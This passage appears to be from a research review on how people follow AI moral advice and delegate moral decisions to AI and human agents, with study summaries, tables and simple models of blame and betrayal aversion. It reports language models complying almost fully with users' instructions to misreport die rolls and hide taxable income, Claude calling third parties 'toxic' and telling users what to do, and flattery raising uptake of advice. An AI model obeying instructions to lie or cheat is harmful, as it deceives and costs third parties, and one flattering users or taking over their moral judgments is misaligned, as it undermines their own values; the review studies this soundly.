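The third study, with 663 participants, compared good reasons, neutral padding and absurd reasons. All the advice favoured the selfish option. People moved about 7 points towards that option after the padding. Judging by the averages, they moved roughly 10 points towards it after good reasons, which was not reliably more than after the padding. After the absurd reasons, they moved about 7 points away from it.

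Participants' own accounts didn't match this pattern. Those given good reasons were more likely to say the reasons made them rethink, although their answers had not moved reliably further than those of people given padding. People in all three groups were equally likely to say they would have answered the same way whatever AdviceAI recommended. Most also disagreed that the recommendation itself was a reason to change their answer.

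To explain why people defer "but not blindly", Landes and colleagues propose that people check whether the advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong. They compare this to how people look over AI-written code or a routine email for obvious faults without forming a real opinion of whether it is right.

The evidence for this is good but has gaps, one of them statistical. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that good reasons could have added anywhere from nothing to about 7 points, and 7 points would double the effect of a bare recommendation. The study rules out that reasons did most of the persuading, but they may still have made a meaningful contribution.

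The third study also had no group that answered twice without advice. First answers leaned towards altruism, so people who drifted towards the middle on a second try would look as if selfish advice had persuaded them. Drift alone can't explain the results, because the group that read absurd reasons moved away from the middle, as did people given altruistic advice in the second study. But it could account for some of the 7 points.

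"Deference" may also be the wrong word. Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of it: people who defer should follow a credible adviser more than a poor one, and they should follow a bare recommendation about as much as a reasoned one. The studies found the second sign but not the first. AdviceAI's users seem to have given a recommendation some weight regardless of who made it. This is close to what the escape account predicts, and it is a weaker attitude than treating the AI as a moral authority.

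The claim that people don't follow AI advice blindly rests on how they responded to the absurd reasons. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that these reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about the result. A reason involving sentient laptops is also very easy to reject. One of the "good" reasons was that the uncle would probably see the sale as a smart financial move. Nothing in the dilemma supports this, yet the advice containing it still swayed people. People who notice nonsense may therefore still miss a convenient assumption.

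### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a Moscow study, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people hear others give the same wrong answer before giving their own. Participants judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas aloud. On 12 of them, they first heard an answer chosen to contradict what people usually say.

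One group heard this answer on a video call from six people who posed as fellow participants but worked for the researchers. A second group heard it from an AI, and a third heard it from an AI that added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. The AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, which a hidden researcher played at the right moments. Each group had about 41 people.

People conformed more to an AI that gave reasons than to one that did not. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, they scored 1.23 with reasons and 1.56 without, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. People responding to a human majority scored 1.12, which was not reliably different from the score for the AI that gave reasons.

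Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the human group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that didn't. People apparently agreed with the group to avoid standing out, but agreed with the AI sincerely. In interviews, people who had heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss it as soulless or not fully trained. People who had also heard its reasons thought it knew the moral norms, and some said it had confirmed that they were on the right track.

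However, Venerina and colleagues' description of the index conflicts with how they interpret it. They describe it as the distance from answers derived from an unadvised control group, and they treat a small distance as conformity to the AI. But the AI contradicted the control group's usual answers, so a small distance from those would mean that people had resisted it. Their conclusion holds only if they actually measured distance from the AI's scripted answers. They also don't report how the control group compares on this index, so it is unclear whether the bare AI answers changed anyone's answers.

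| Experiment | Participants | Task | Did reasons add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Justification optional* | 1,269 | One footbridge dilemma | No reliable difference |
| Landes and colleagues, third study | 663 | One everyday dilemma, selfish advice only | No reliable difference, and absurd reasons backfired |
| Venerina and colleagues | 165 | 18 trolley-type dilemmas, answered aloud | Yes, a large difference |

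The two experiments that found no difference are much larger, and their measures are described more clearly. The Moscow result could still hold in its own setting, where people heard an AI give one objectionable answer after another. They may have concluded that the AI was broken unless it explained its answers, whereas someone who reads a single unexplained recommendation has little reason to suspect a fault. If so, people in Moscow were also judging whether the advice seemed good enough, and decided it wasn't when it came without an explanation.

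People may also not have judged the reasons on their merits. Some of the reasons invoked the "principle of double effect", the doctrine that it can be permissible to cause a harm you foresee but don't intend. Someone unfamiliar with the doctrine can't weigh it, but can take it as a sign that the machine knows some ethics. The answers with reasons were also longer than those without, a difference that Landes and colleagues removed with padding. An experiment that varied both the number of objectionable recommendations and the quality of the reasons could separate these explanations.

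### Who changes their mind

Tamura and colleagues tested stronger persuasion in Japan, where 56 younger and 74 older adults first judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas. The experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a video of ChatGPT arguing against it from five perspectives. Participants read the counterargument aloud and judged again. In the switch dilemma, 32 percent reversed their judgment, as did 37 percent in the footbridge dilemma.

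| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed (19–28) | Older adults who reversed (65–83) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.2% | 39.2% |
| Footbridge | 32.1% | 40.5% |

Across both dilemmas, the difference between older and younger adults in how often they reversed their answers fell just short of statistical significance. Older adults did shift their answers by significantly more points, but only in the switch dilemma, and even though they had been more confident in their first answers. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed had scored lower on nearly every part of an intelligence test than those who held firm. Tamura and colleagues suggest that those who reversed were using the AI to save mental effort. But only 12 percent of the older group had ever used a language model, compared with 84 percent of the younger group, so the novelty of the technology may explain some of the difference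 between the age groups.

Their results also bear on the idea that people use advice to escape a hard decision. As that idea predicts, people who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their answer in both cases. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it. But people who find a question difficult have good reason to listen to arguments about it, so the pattern fits honest reconsideration equally well. Wolff found that people revised their decisions more often when they considered the advice helpful, which again fits both explanations.

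Neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who reversed. This agrees with what Landes and colleagues found when they varied the adviser's quality. The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT was especially persuasive, because nobody received the same counterarguments from a human. Having to read the counterarguments aloud to an experimenter may also have encouraged people to give in.

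### Expert advice under time pressure

Advice on a dilemma can include facts and calculations as well as moral judgment, and people may trust an AI more with one than with the other. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, separated the two in a simulation where 428 participants played drone operators. Some delivered gas masks after a chemical accident, while others chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, knowing that the wreckage could kill people on the ground.

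Each decision had three options and a 30-second limit. A rescuer might choose between an 83 percent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 percent chance of saving 87 and a 48 percent chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others. Participants made four such decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. For some, the expert advised and they chose, while for others the expert chose and they could veto it.

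Participants trusted the AI's ability more than the human expert's (5.66 against 5.15) but its morals less (4.46 against 5.00). Many also marked words such as "sincere" as not applicable to the AI. Their behaviour followed neither rating closely. In the first decision, they rejected the human's choice 50 percent of the time and the AI's 52 percent. By the fourth, those rates had fallen to 43 percent for the human and 38 percent for the AI. They rejected the AI's choice significantly less often in the last two decisions, but in the second they rejected the human's less often, by a non-significant six percentage points. This is therefore weak evidence that they preferred the AI. It made no significant difference whether the expert, human or AI, gave advice or made the decision.

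These participants overruled each expert in around half of the decisions. The experts never gave clearly bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught it. Participants also didn't record a choice before receiving advice, so these figures measure how often they agreed with the expert, not how much the expert influenced them. Tolmeijer and colleagues also asked about responsibility for the collateral damage. Participants held the AI much less responsible than the human expert (2.64 against 4.39 on a seven-point scale), but considered themselves equally responsible whichever expert advised them.

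*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers, also found that military cadets' moral judgments were malleable. It leaves open whether people come to trust such advisers on moral matters specifically or are just generally open to influence from machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues' ratings suggest that machines can influence people's moral decisions without moral trust.

### After the conversation

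All of these experiments measured judgments within minutes of the advice. Landes and colleagues suspect the effects they found may be short-lived, because people who adopt a new view without being convinced by reasons have little to keep them from dropping it.

One small experiment points the other way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot made their judgments stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. Two weeks later the effects were larger, while judgments of the other four scenarios had not changed. Participants did not realise that the first chatbot had been trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally convincing. But the first chatbot did not change how severely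 they would punish the conduct. Persuasive effects do not usually grow with time, and a sample of 53 is too small to establish that they do. These were also conversations designed to persuade, unlike the single paragraphs in the studies by Landes and colleagues.

The best evidence on whether people act on an AI's advice comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5 percent said they had followed its tips about hobbies.

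People were no more careful when more was at stake. Over 60 percent reported following advice that an automated grader classed as high-stakes (consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming). Among people with the most severe problems, the figure was 62 percent. Giving the model personal information about users slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, but users already inclined to agree may have prompted more flattery. Following the advice had no more lasting benefit for well-being than talking about hobbies.

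The trial has limits as evidence about moral advice. Relationship problems often contain moral questions, but Luettgau and colleagues did not separate out those cases. They relied on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice, and someone who had already planned to see a doctor could truthfully report following advice to see one. They did not compare the AI with a human adviser. They also filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the figures don't show how people respond to bad advice.

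People leave value judgments to AI even when no researcher prompts them to. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. One category covers users who delegate moral judgments to the AI. In some of these conversations, Claude called people it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user valued.

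Severe cases of delegated moral judgment were rarer than the most common severe problem, the risk of users forming false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers don't know what caused the increase, though a change in which users leave ratings may partly explain it.

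Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmless in itself and count a conversation only if it could lead people to judge or act against their own values, so these rates don't measure moral deference in the sense that Landes and colleagues use. Someone who asks Claude about the laptop, reads one sensible paragraph and sells the laptop online would probably not be counted. Yet the experiments found this behaviour to be common, and people are unlikely to report it because they tend to believe they would have made the same decision anyway.

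## Handing a moral decision to an AI and sharing the blame

Someone who delegates a decision, instead of just taking advice on it, may feel less responsible for the outcome. Economists studied this with human delegates before they turned to AI. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews experiments in which people behaved more selfishly when they could leave a choice to somebody else, and onlookers punished them less for it.

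### Why delegating can feel cheaper

Suppose someone can gain $5 by treating another person unfairly. Taking the money can make them feel guilty or uncomfortable about seeing themselves as unfair. Köbis and colleagues use these feelings to explain why many people pass up profitable lies. Delegating the decision makes the money less certain, because the delegate might refuse or do something else, but it may leave the person feeling less guilty.

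A simple inequality illustrates the trade-off, although none of the experiments below tested it in this form. Delegating beats acting selfishly in person when

(chance that the delegate gets the money × money) − (share of the moral cost that remains × moral cost) > money − moral cost

Say the delegate has an 80 percent chance of getting the $5, and half of the moral cost remains. Delegating is then worth $4 minus half the moral cost, and behaving fairly is worth nothing either way. The best option depends on how bad the person would feel, expressed in dollars:

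| Moral cost of acting selfishly | Value of doing it oneself | Value of delegating | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4.00 | $3.50 | Do it oneself |
| $4 | $1.00 | $2.00 | Delegate |
| $6 | −$1.00 | $1.00 | Delegate |
| $10 | −$5.00 | −$1.00 | Behave fairly |

With these numbers, anyone whose moral cost is between $2 and $8 delegates. Those between $5 and $8 would have behaved fairly without the option to delegate, so having it makes them more selfish. Delegating becomes more tempting if the delegate is more obedient or if the way of delegating leaves less guilt, and both could be true of an AI. A person who fears being betrayed by the delegate would subtract a further cost.

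### Reluctance in one study, demand in another

Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, tested whether people would let a machine do a task that affected someone else. Participants were hesitant to do so, and observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor participants' trust in it accounted for this, and neither did the other explanations the researchers tested in a follow-up survey. Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people may simply dislike the use of machines in the moral domain.

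Hüholt and Szech found more demand for an AI delegate than for a human one in two experiments with 5,639 participants. The decision was between two real donations. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to give one child a mosquito net. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. As in the switch dilemma, participants had to act to help more people. Those who decided for themselves had 20 seconds to choose. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' pay.

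Before choosing, participants in one group could delegate the decision to an AI, and those in the other could delegate it to a fellow participant, whose own choice the researchers would then copy. Delegators would never learn which charity received the money. In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 percent of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75 percent of those offered a human. Some participants chose which donation to destroy instead of which to make, but this did not reliably change how many delegated. In the second experiment, with representative samples from Germany and the US, the figures were 27.8 percent for the AI and 18.3 percent for the human.

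The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the same people others were reluctant to delegate to.

These participants had no money to gain, so the inequality above does not apply directly, but delegating could still relieve them of an unpleasant choice. In the second experiment, 41 percent of those who found the decision very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8 percent of those who found it very easy. Participants may also have wanted to save effort, but delegating to a human would have saved them just as much.

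Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, Gogoll and Uhl used a purely mathematical task. A calculation has a right answer, so delegating it spares nobody a dilemma, whereas choosing between one child and seven can be uncomfortable however carefully someone thinks about it. Hüholt and Szech also note that observers in Gogoll and Uhl's 2018 study rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person. Participants who expected this had a reason to avoid the machine. Nobody judged the donors in the other study, so they did not have that reason. ChatGPT was also released between the two studies, and more people may now think an AI can handle a moral decision.

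An experiment from 2019 makes it harder to explain the results by any one of these differences alone. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, 149 participants solved visual logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. That participant could reward or punish them for the choice. The puzzles had right answers, someone judged the delegators, and ChatGPT did not exist yet. Even so, 56.2 percent delegated when the delegate was a machine and 46.1 percent when it was a human. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation from these figures suggests that a strong preference for the human is unlikely.

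These participants had seen how often their delegate made mistakes, and the machine's error rate matched the humans'. Perhaps people are less reluctant to use a machine when they know its error rate, although this fits poorly with Gogoll and Uhl's finding that perceived usefulness did not explain the reluctance. Researchers would have to vary the task, the audience and the information about the machine one at a time to find out which matters.

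### Believing that the AI knows better

In the first donation experiment, Hüholt and Szech asked people why they had delegated. Based on the published percentages, 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 to a human. Of the 68, 30 said the AI would make a better decision, while only one of the 27 said this about the human. Almost equal numbers said they wanted to hand over responsibility, 13 with the AI and 12 with the human. By their own account, more participants chose the AI mainly because they trusted its judgment, not because they wanted to avoid responsibility.

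Hüholt and Szech suspect that this confidence is partly an excuse. Leaving a moral choice to a random stranger is hard to justify, because the stranger has no better claim to make it. But an AI might be better at making moral choices, and participants had no information to the contrary. Economists call such ambiguity "moral wiggle room" because it lets people act selfishly while telling themselves they had a respectable motive.

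To test this, the researchers made the donation hypothetical for half of the participants in the second experiment. Sincere beliefs about what AI can do should not depend on whether a donation is real. An excuse is more useful when it is. Participants rated the AI's capability on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, when the delegate was an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
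| Delegated, when the delegate was a human | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's capability, when the delegate was an AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's capability, when the delegate was a human | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People thought better of AI when they could use it to avoid a real decision. They also credited it with slightly more capacity to feel (1.83 against 1.70), but not with more capacity to think. Bigman and Gray argued that people won't let machines make moral decisions because they see too little mind in them. These results suggest that having a use for a machine's judgment can also lead people to see more mind in it.

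The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, so the difference in ratings is not due to who was in each group. But it is small, and even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale. It could also come from what participants were told rather than from a wish to avoid the decision. Those with a real donation learned that an AI would actually decide where money went, which may have suggested, in a way a hypothetical AI did not, that the researchers considered it competent. Showing the same instructions to people who had no decision to avoid would help to separate the two explanations.

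Delegators also reported feeling less responsible than people who decided for themselves, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale and by a further 0.24 points when the delegate was an AI. Hüholt and Szech leave open whether delegating reduced people's sense of responsibility or whether people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

### Getting a machine to cheat

Köbis and colleagues gave participants something to gain from delegating. In their first two studies, part of a series of 13 experiments, people in the US reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point. The rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers could see who lied, which they can't do in the private version of the task. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

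In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Wrote down what it should report for each number | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of training examples | About 50% |
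| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second study, 205 of the 801 participants had to report the rolls themselves, and the other 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of those 596 delegated, whichever method was available, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first study. People did not delegate more often when the method made cheating easier, as the researchers had predicted, but those who used such methods cheated more.

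Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit participants' instructions had to be. Participants who wrote rules had to state that a one should be reported as a six, while those who turned a dial towards profit could leave the method to the machine and never mention lying. In terms of the inequality, a vaguer instruction reduces the participant's share of the moral cost.

This doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent when people had to write the lie into a rule for the machine. The researchers had not expected that drop. People may feel that a lie is less their own simply because a machine carries it out. Those who wrote rules also made their choice in advance, while those who reported for themselves had to look at each die roll and misstate it to cheat.

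The dial had seven settings, and only the most accurate one counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time, which is close to the observed result. The figure for the dial therefore does not mean that 85 percent of people wanted the machine to lie as much as possible. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, so the methods did differ.

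Users can tune an AI for their own ends by picking its training examples. Participants chose from three sets of examples. In one, every report matched the die roll. In another, some reports were too high, and in the third, every report was a six. About half of the participants chose one of the two dishonest sets, so they, rather than a company, made the machine dishonest. A separate group shown the examples usually predicted the machine's behavior correctly, so confusion about what the examples would do is unlikely to explain the choice.

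Users tuned the machine by training it, but in a very simple way. The machine was a small algorithm that inflated rolls according to past participants' reports, and users could only pick a ready-made set of those reports. The result is much better evidence of what people will ask for when they control the training than of how a language model would behave if they trained one.

### Humans who refuse and machines that comply

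The next experiments by Köbis and colleagues used instructions in ordinary language, which can be given to either a person or a language model. For the die-roll task, 390 participants wrote instructions for both kinds of agent. The participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no reliable evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people.

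The researchers passed the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned more if they complied. When told to cheat fully by reporting only sixes, the people complied about 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 95 percent. In a later test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, complied with 79 percent. These models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

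A second task had more realistic stakes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. They could keep everything they did not declare. In this task, they did ask machines to be slightly more dishonest, telling them to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

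| When told to declare nothing, the agent | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared everything | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of the income | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing | 26% | 61% |

Humans and machines were equally likely to defy the instruction completely. But many humans compromised by hiding only part of the income, while machines that complied almost always did so in full.

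Instructions could make the models more honest, but general ones worked poorly. Reminding a model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had much less effect on the newer models than on GPT-4. A sentence forbidding the specific lie, added at the end of the user's message, worked best. But a developer would need to write one for each way of cheating, which is impractical for a general assistant.

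An obedient delegate raises the chance of getting the money, so by the inequality it should attract people who want to cheat. A further experiment supports this. Participants saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The evidence for moral cost itself is weaker. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment but found no clear pattern in the answers, so their explanation rests on what people chose rather than on the feelings they reported. The sums were also tiny. People might respond differently if a lie earned them thousands of dollars or got a colleague fired.

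### Does the AI take any of the blame?

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, describes a dictator game in which one participant split $10 with another. The participant could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 percent did it. They gave significantly less money than those who did not use it.

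People who chose to involve ChatGPT may have differed from the rest to begin with. The researchers found that prosocial people, who generally care more about others' outcomes, were more likely to involve it. The inequality predicts this, because people with a higher moral cost have more to gain from reducing it and should be more willing to spend time on it. Participants who held the AI more responsible also used it more, although some may have assigned it responsibility only afterwards, to justify what they had done.

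Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no such relief. Their participants also played a dictator game, but made the decision jointly with either another human or a machine. The type of partner did not reliably affect how responsible or guilty people felt, and had only a small, non-significant effect on how they divided the money. People may find it harder to excuse themselves when they are assigned a machine than when they choose to use one. A program from 2018 may also have seemed less like someone to blame than ChatGPT does.

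Delegators might escape other people's blame even if they still blame themselves. In the puzzle experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines*, participants could raise or cut the pay of the person whose decision had affected them. When a machine delegate failed, they gave the delegator an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for someone whose own work failed. In the comparison with human delegates, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that machines can help people evade punishment.

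That conclusion depends on comparing the two kinds of delegator directly (€1.30 against €0.83), and a rough calculation suggests the difference could easily be due to chance. It also conflicts with the 2018 result, in which observers were harder on people who used machines. Participants did not seem to expect leniency, since they did not delegate reliably more often to the machine.

### Open and hidden delegation

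In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) studied how the other party reacts when someone lets ChatGPT decide. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five standard two-player games for money. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. One player in each pair had ChatGPT available to make decisions, and both players received the resulting payoffs.

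Participants delegated 38 percent of their decisions when the other player would know about it and 42 percent when the delegation was hidden. The difference is reliable but small, so most of the delegation did not depend on secrecy. Participants also rated hidden delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation.

They had some reason to prefer it. Players who knew they were facing ChatGPT made lower offers, trusted less and cooperated less than they did with a human, even though a real person would still receive the payoff. This reduced expected earnings by 6 percent on average, and by 10 percent in the ultimatum game. Players who did not know whether they were facing ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards a human, although they expected others to be delegating. A separate group of 647 people struggled to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, which suggests the players would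 also have had trouble finding out.

The other players were probably reacting to the AI itself rather than punishing the decision to delegate. Their generosity and cooperation did not differ reliably between pairs in which a player chose to use ChatGPT and pairs in which the computer assigned it at random. The design may have exaggerated the reaction. Players in the open version had to state one decision for a human opponent and another for ChatGPT, which may have prompted them to give different answers.

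Dvorak and colleagues also let some participants personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they favoured selfishness or altruism. Personalisation by instruction did not change how often people delegated (39 percent with it and 40 percent without) or how the other players responded.

Players in these games may delegate for moral or strategic reasons. A player may let ChatGPT make an ultimatum offer to avoid feeling greedy, or because it seems likely to judge correctly what the other player will accept. So the 38 and 42 percent figures don't measure the share of moral decisions that people would hand to an AI.

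### Giving up control

Even where people preferred an AI delegate to a human one, most kept the decision themselves. When Hüholt and Szech offered participants an AI to make a real donation decision, about 70 percent declined. Even more declined a human delegate, so the refusals in the AI group don't by themselves show an aversion to AI.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) measured the same people's willingness to delegate to an AI and to a human. In two laboratory experiments, one about hiring and one about forecasting, participants could earn money by deciding well. They delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even after learning that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a wish to make one's own decisions.

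If so, assuring people that an AI is trustworthy would do little to change their minds, because trust was not the main obstacle. The wish to stay in control could also have contributed to the reluctance that Gogoll and Uhl found, which trust did not explain. However, neither hiring for profit nor forecasting forces people to weigh one person's welfare against another's. In a painful moral choice, people may want both to stay in control and to be rid of the decision, and Hüholt and Szech's figures on difficulty suggest that the second wish becomes relatively stronger as the choice gets harder.

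In a study by Köbis and colleagues, the participants who wrote instructions had done the task themselves, delegated it to a person and delegated it to a machine. Afterwards, 74 percent said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but a majority of those who had cheated shared it, even though they had the most guilt to avoid by delegating.

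## Betrayal aversion toward human and algorithmic advisers

Betrayal aversion is the extra dislike people feel for a loss when a party they trusted caused it rather than chance. Anyone who relies on an adviser or delegate risks such a loss, because it may be serving someone else. Suppose the laptop seller follows a chatbot's advice to break the promise, then learns that the chatbot's maker earns a commission on online sales. The seller has damaged a relationship with an uncle and may also resent having been used.

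If people feel less betrayed by machines than by humans, they have a reason to choose an AI regardless of how good its judgment is. Almost all the evidence on this comes from games about money, so it bears only indirectly on moral decisions.

### Putting a price on betrayal

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) measured betrayal aversion by asking people what odds they would need before taking a risk. In its trust game, the first player could choose a sure $10 for each player or trust the second player, who then chose either $15 each or $22 for themselves and $8 for the first player.

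The researchers asked first players for their minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of having a trustworthy partner at which they would take the risk. If the actual share of trustworthy partners was at least that high, the first player took the risk, and otherwise both players got $10. Nobody could gain by giving a false answer. Another group faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome instead of the second player.

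The answer depends on how good or bad each outcome feels:

minimum acceptable probability = (value of sure outcome − value of bad outcome) ÷ (value of good outcome − value of bad outcome)

Someone who cares only about their own expected earnings needs a probability of (10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8), or about 0.29, in both games. If being betrayed feels as bad as losing another $3, the bad outcome in the trust game is worth $5 instead of $8, and the required probability rises to (10 − 5) ÷ (15 − 5), or 0.50. It stays at about 0.29 with the urn, because a bad draw isn't a betrayal.

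The 31 first players in the trust game asked for an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.32 among the 29 who faced the urn. By the formula, someone who asks for 0.54 and otherwise cares only about money is treating betrayal as a further loss of about $3.90, almost twice the $2 they would actually lose. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) later found the same reluctance to depend on another person in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

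### Betrayal or just loss?

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, could produce a similar gap because people may expect different odds from a person than from an urn. A first player who expects most partners to be fair might be counting on $15 and see $8 as a large loss, while someone with no idea what is in the urn might compare $8 only with the sure $10.

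Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, held the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors could find out they had been betrayed. Being able to find out reduced investment by about a third. Loss aversion can't easily explain that, because the chance of betrayal was the same either way.

Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, had the same 56 students play both a trust game and a lottery version. The odds in both came from the choices of the same pool of students, so there was no reason to expect them to differ. About 45 percent of the students demanded better odds in the trust game, 23 percent demanded the same odds in both, and 32 percent demanded better odds in the lottery. The average gap was only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 in the original experiment. These students had played trust games before,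 which may have made betrayal less upsetting. But the results suggest that many people are not betrayal averse, and that the average gap depends a good deal on how researchers measure betrayal aversion.

A more recent experiment by Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, still found a sizeable effect. Participants could keep a small stake or risk half of it for a chance to double it. They took fewer risks when failure meant that a partner took the money than when they lost it by chance at the same odds. In the researchers' statistical model, betrayal aversion reduced cooperation more than loss aversion did, although, according to the journal's assessment, the modelling needed more justification.

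### Airbags that kill

People expect some objects, such as airbags, to protect them. In a 2003 study described by Aimone and colleagues, Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars with different airbags. With the first airbag, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2 percent. With the second it was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived.

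The second car is almost twice as safe, but only 32.6 percent of participants chose it. Koehler and Gershoff found similar results for smoke alarms and vaccines. They concluded that people trust safety products and feel betrayed when those products cause the harm they should prevent. In *betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), a later reply to Cass Sunstein, they defended this attitude against the suggestion that it is merely a faulty moral shortcut.

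If an airbag can betray its owner, an algorithm presumably can too, but researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires an intention, which an airbag lacks. People's choice of cars doesn't establish that they feel betrayed by the airbag itself. They might instead blame the manufacturer, or find death by airbag more horrible than death by collision.

### An adviser with a conflict of interest

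*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid, Ball and Dogan, 2025) tested whether people are averse to betrayal by an algorithm. The editors of the special issue it appeared in call it the first direct test (*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*). An earlier version is a chapter of Kormylo's dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023). The details and figures below come from the dissertation and may differ from those in the published article.

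The researchers start from a simple model of what an adviser is worth:

value of using the adviser = expected return − cost of risk − (probability of betrayal × cost of betrayal)

The value of using an adviser depends on the expected return, the risk, and the chance of feeling betrayed. Only the first two matter when investing alone. Risk lowers the value more when returns vary more or the investor dislikes variation more. Suppose that, after allowing for risk, the adviser is worth 10 cents more per round than investing alone, but betrays the investor in one round out of ten. For an investor who would pay 50 cents to avoid feeling betrayed once, betrayal lowers the adviser's value by an average of 5 cents per round, so the investor should still use the adviser. For one who would pay $1.50, it lowers the value by 15 cents, so that investor should invest alone despite the lower risk-adjusted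 return.

The researchers made three predictions:

1. People will use a human adviser less if he might betray them.
2. They will also use an algorithm less if it might betray them, because people tend to apply social rules to computers even when they know that computers have no intentions.
3. The drop will be smaller for the algorithm, because people have a shallower relationship with it.

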